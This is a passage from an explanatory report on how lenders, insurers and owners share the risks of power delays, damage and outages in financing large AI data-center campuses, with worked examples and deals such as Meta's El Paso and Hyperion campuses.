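| Transformer burns out before opening | $140 million from delay in start-up (DSU) cover | 28 |
| Same failure, but the utility is also eight months late | $28 million from DSU | Almost 6 |
| Utility's line is a year late | Nothing | 0 |
| Switchgear on the campus burns after opening | $167 million from business interruption (BI) cover | 34 |
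| Utility's substation burns after opening | $10 million from service interruption cover | 2 |
| Long grid outage without damage | $5 million from the parametric policy | 1 |

Lenders want a cash reserve as well as insurance because even a valid claim doesn't cover the start of a delay. With a 60-day waiting period, the owner owes almost $10 million in interest before DSU cover begins, and the insurer may take months longer to agree on the amount it will pay. Builder's risk insurance pays for the transformer, but it covers the interest only if the owner has added cover for such costs.

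### Why lenders ask for more cover than owners

Lenders demand insurance limits equal to the full construction cost, but Swiss Re says insurers can support only a fraction of that at competitive prices. Joe Peiser of Aon told Snape that outside financing often requires more insurance than a large technology company would choose to buy.

Owners and lenders disagree because they would lose different amounts. Suppose engineers estimate that the worst realistic event would destroy $400 million of the example campus, and the owner buys a $400 million limit. If a tornado destroyed the whole campus, the lender would be owed $840 million and the insurance would cover less than half of that. The special-purpose company's owner can lose no more than the $360 million it put in. The owner also pays for any extra insurance, while the lender gets much of the benefit.

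The two sides can compromise by basing the limit on a harsher loss estimate. Wells (2026), in *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers*, quotes S&P's explanation of the two common estimates. The probable maximum loss assumes some safety measures fail, while the maximum foreseeable loss assumes all do. For a fire, the maximum foreseeable loss might assume that the sprinklers don't work and the fire spreads until it burns itself out.

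S&P's June 2026 research, *The Insurance Gap Is Reshaping Hyperscale Data Center Finance*, argues that limited insurance could limit borrowing. According to Captive International's *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits* (2026), S&P expects available cover to support the part of a campus's value that lenders think they could recover after a disaster. S&P adds that the market may be underestimating how much of the remaining risk has moved to lenders.

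For example, the $10 billion campus in the previous section had a $2.5 billion insurance limit, and a tornado caused a $3.2 billion loss. If lenders had provided $7 billion, the surviving buildings and the insurance money would still be worth more than the loan. But the owner could not finish repairs and collect full rent until someone paid the $700 million that insurance didn't cover. A cautious lender might therefore offer $6.3 billion and require the owner to put in $3.7 billion instead of $3 billion.

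S&P sees the same gap as good news for insurers. Delpuech told Insurance Business that it shows discipline, because insurers haven't taken on more risk than they can handle to win fashionable business. That doesn't reassure lenders, because someone else has to bear the risk that insurers refuse.

*Aon CEO Greg Case Says Data Center Clusters Could Limit Debt Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Case's warning that clusters of campuses may make insurance harder to get and complicate access to debt. Aon has a commercial interest because it sells that insurance, but the concern is reasonable where many borrowers depend on the same substations.

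### When the owner cannot buy enough insurance

Loan agreements often let lenders waive an insurance requirement if the cover isn't available at a reasonable price. A lender that grants a waiver can ask for something in return, such as a guarantee, a larger reserve or a higher interest rate.

At the example campus, a reserve covering a full year of interest would hold $59 million. If the owner borrowed that money at 7% and it earned 4% in the bank, the reserve would cost about $1.8 million a year. Raising the loan's interest rate by half a percentage point would cost the owner $4.2 million a year. When the main worry is late power, the reserve is better for both the lender and the owner because it covers the interest during the delay. A higher rate compensates the lender for the risk but increases what the owner owes in a year without rent.

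A guarantee can replace much more insurance than a cash reserve can, if the company that signs it is rich enough. According to Carrier Management, S&P thinks lenders' protection now depends partly on guarantees, cash reserves and strong commitments from a project's owners. At Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, additional guarantees cover insurance shortfalls.

### A $14 billion campus with $450 million of insurance

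Meta's data center campus in El Paso, Texas, has a development cost of about $14 billion and a bond offering of $12.6 billion, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%.

The project's property insurance has a limit of $427 million during construction and $450 million once the campus opens, according to Zhitong Finance's *Meta (META.US) and BlackRock (BLK.US)'s $14 billion data center*. Either limit is about 3% of the project's cost, far below the third to a half that S&P considers normal for very large campuses. Interest is about $79 million a month at the bonds' reported yield of 7.534%, so the $218 million of delay cover equals less than three months' interest.

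The owners probably chose to buy less insurance than they could have. Zhitong Finance blames the low limits on a shortage of insurance capacity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Marsh, which advised on the program, usually arranges $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion for the largest construction projects. Marsh also recommended much less insurance than it could have sold, although Zhitong Finance notes a possible conflict of interest because Marsh served both Meta and BlackRock.

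The construction policy costs about $5 million a year. Interest on the bonds would rise by the same amount if investors demanded 0.04 percentage points more because of the thin cover. Owners therefore have reason to consider the effect on their interest rate when deciding how much insurance to buy.

Bondholders rely mainly on Meta, which guarantees about $13 billion of the campus's value. That amount declines over the first 16 years of the lease. S&P says Meta must also cover a shortfall of up to $450 million after insurance pays. On the most generous reading, insurance and Meta would together pay for $900 million of damage, or 6% of the project's cost.

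Meta can also end the lease without penalty if a disaster delays the project by more than 18 months. Some power equipment now takes longer than that to replace, so a tornado that destroyed it could leave the bondholders without a tenant. They would then need to know whether the $13 billion guarantee still applied.

S&P gave the bonds a preliminary rating of A+, and Fitch expected to rate them one step higher, at AA-, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. Despite these strong ratings, investors demanded almost a percentage point more than the 6.58% that Hyperion's bonds paid. Sentiment about AI debt had changed in the nine months between the two deals, so the thin insurance is at most one reason for the higher yield.

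### Leases that start the rent on a fixed date

A lease can protect lenders from late power by making the tenant pay from an agreed date, whether or not the site is ready. At Hyperion, that date is June 1, 2029, according to highyieldharry in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. Another investment blogger, findvalue23, writes in *Study* that if construction is late, Meta still pays full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also pays construction costs above 105% of the budget.

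Suppose the example campus had the same clause and opened a year late. The tenant would pay $180 million during the delay, enough to cover the year's interest. If the owner spread the repayment of this money over ten years through lower rent, the rent would fall to $162 million a year. That would still cover the loan payments, which would be about $79 million a year over 20 years, including interest.

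These promises made Hyperion easy to finance. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee started a bidding war among lenders. The Information reports that S&P considered the project itself fairly risky but rated the debt A+, one step below Meta's own rating, because of Meta's support.

Related Digital and Blackstone are building a 974 MW campus in Michigan that is leased to Oracle on similar terms, but its debt has a weaker rating. KBRA (2026), a rating agency, rated the project's $14 billion of notes BBB, the second-lowest investment-grade rating. Oracle must start paying rent on a fixed date and cannot cancel because of late delivery. Oracle also runs and maintains the buildings. KBRA expects the leases to have no service level agreements, so the owner should not owe credits for outages.

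KBRA expects the Michigan project's income to average 1.14 times its debt payments. The example campus would have a ratio of about 2.1 after running costs of $1 million a month. At 1.14, losing just over 12% of a year's income, or about six weeks' worth, would leave too little to pay the lenders. Such a thin margin makes sense only if the tenant pays almost regardless of what happens to the buildings. KBRA says it could raise the project's rating after the Michigan campus opens if Oracle's credit improves, and lower it if damage reduces the income available for debt payments.

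A fixed start date for rent protects lenders only if the tenant can afford to pay for a building it can't use, and smaller tenants may not be able to.

### Contracts for electricity and connections

Lenders can also refuse to release most of a loan until the utility has signed a firm connection agreement. Suppose the owner of the example campus can draw only $240 million before then, and the utility announces a one-year delay. If the owner pauses construction, the year's interest is $17 million instead of $59 million. Bonds like those for Hyperion and El Paso offer less of this protection, because the borrower raises all the money at the start.

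If a non-firm connection let the campus open a year sooner and the lease allowed occasional power cuts, the lender would usually be better off accepting it than insisting on a firm connection, because the extra rent would far exceed the cost of the cuts.

Staged payments also create risk. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes projects as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, in which one failure can expose both backers and insurers to losses. For example, if a power line is late, the project could miss a milestone, the lender could stop paying, the contractor could stop work, and the insurer could suspend cover because the site has been idle for 90 days.

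A developer with its own power plant often signs a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. The minimum payment assures the power plant's lenders that the plant will have income, but it adds to the data center's fixed costs. The example campus would use about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it had agreed to buy at least 80% of that at $80 per megawatt-hour, it would owe $39 million even if the halls opened a year late. With interest, the owner would need $98 million while receiving no rent. Lenders to the campus should check that the payments start only when the halls are ready, or that the tenant has to make them.

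### If a contractor fails

A contractor's bankruptcy can delay a data center's power just as a slow utility can, especially if the contractor was building the substation. Peiser expects contractor credit to become a higher priority for the insurance industry over the next year.

Owners can require the contractor to provide a surety bond. If the contractor doesn't finish the work, the company that issued the bond, called a surety, promises to finish it or pay for it, up to a set amount. Unlike an insurer, the surety expects the contractor to pay it back. KBRA estimates that replacing the Michigan contractor would cost 7% to 13% of the contract's maximum price. On an $800 million contract, that would be $56 million to $104 million, so a $100 million bond would cover most of the range.

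Subcontractor default insurance protects the main contractor when a specialist it hired fails. Swiss Re says both products are becoming more important as projects get more complex. Credit insurance covers money that another company owes and can't pay. If an owner paid a contractor $60 million in advance and the contractor went bankrupt, a policy covering 90% of the advance would pay $54 million. Howden sells surety bonds and short-term credit cover as well as property insurance, so it can also earn money when lenders worry about contractors.

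None of these products covers a delay by the utility. The surety guarantees only the contractor's work, and a contractor that finishes on time has met its obligation even if the building has no power.

### Outages after the campus opens

A lender's risk changes once tenants start paying rent. S&P Global says owners typically finance construction with project loans and later issue debt backed by leases. A poor power record could make the lease-backed debt more expensive.

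A short outage can seriously harm a data center's finances if the lease is strict. Insurance Times cites a calculation by Parametrix for a 100 MW site with $144 million in annual rent. A 45-minute outage could cost the site $24 million in service credits, or two months' rent, and reduce its annual cash flow by about 42%. The calculation is hypothetical, and Parametrix sells outage insurance. At the example campus, two months' rent would be $30 million, or half its annual interest.

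Lenders face a greater risk when a tenant leaves. Sharon Haran of Parametrix calls early termination rights "a death penalty to the project". Parametrix's policy covers a few months of rent while the owner looks for a new tenant or tries to persuade the old one to stay.

Good engineering can reassure lenders too. KBRA gave an A+ rating to $3.25 billion of loans to the data center company QTS, citing the company's spare equipment and uptime of at least 99.999%. QTS has never had an outage that gave a tenant the right to leave.

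### Who can bear the losses?

S&P argues that the largest technology companies are well placed to bear uninsured losses because they have large cash reserves and campuses in many places.

But lenders to a special-purpose company can rely on a technology company's wealth only as far as the lease and the guarantees require it to pay, and at El Paso those obligations are limited.

The argument is weakest for developers with one or two campuses and for smaller cloud companies. The owner of the example campus has $360 million invested and no other rent to cover the interest. It needs insurance for physical damage, and it needs either a reserve or a tenant that must pay rent even if the power arrives late.

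CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is much larger but has a similar problem. Its customers' duty to pay depends on it delivering the service, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). How much it can borrow also depends on who the customers are. One loan advances 90% against one class of contracts, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. On $1.2 billion of spending, CoreWeave would need $300 million of its own money at the lower rate, instead of $120 million at the higher one.

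### Obligations that credit ratings may miss

Guarantees can make it hard to tell how much a technology company might have to pay. Meta's guarantee helps the bonds for the Hyperion campus earn a high rating, yet IFR reports that S&P values the same guarantee at zero when it analyzes Meta's own credit. A value of zero may be reasonable for one campus if Meta is unlikely to have to pay. It would be less reassuring if one company guaranteed many campuses and demand for AI fell, because all the guarantees could come due at the same time.

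Mark Habib of S&P has acknowledged that some data center financing may create obligations his agency doesn't capture, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). S&P expects six large companies to invest more than $7 trillion in AI and data centers from 2025 to 2030, so the missed obligations could be a large sum even if they equal only a small share of that investment.

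Some of the risk may also return to insurers. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes new loan structures designed to attract more lenders, including insurance companies. An insurance group that capped its coverage of a campus at $250 million might also own the campus's bonds, and a tornado could then cause it losses on both the policy and the bonds.
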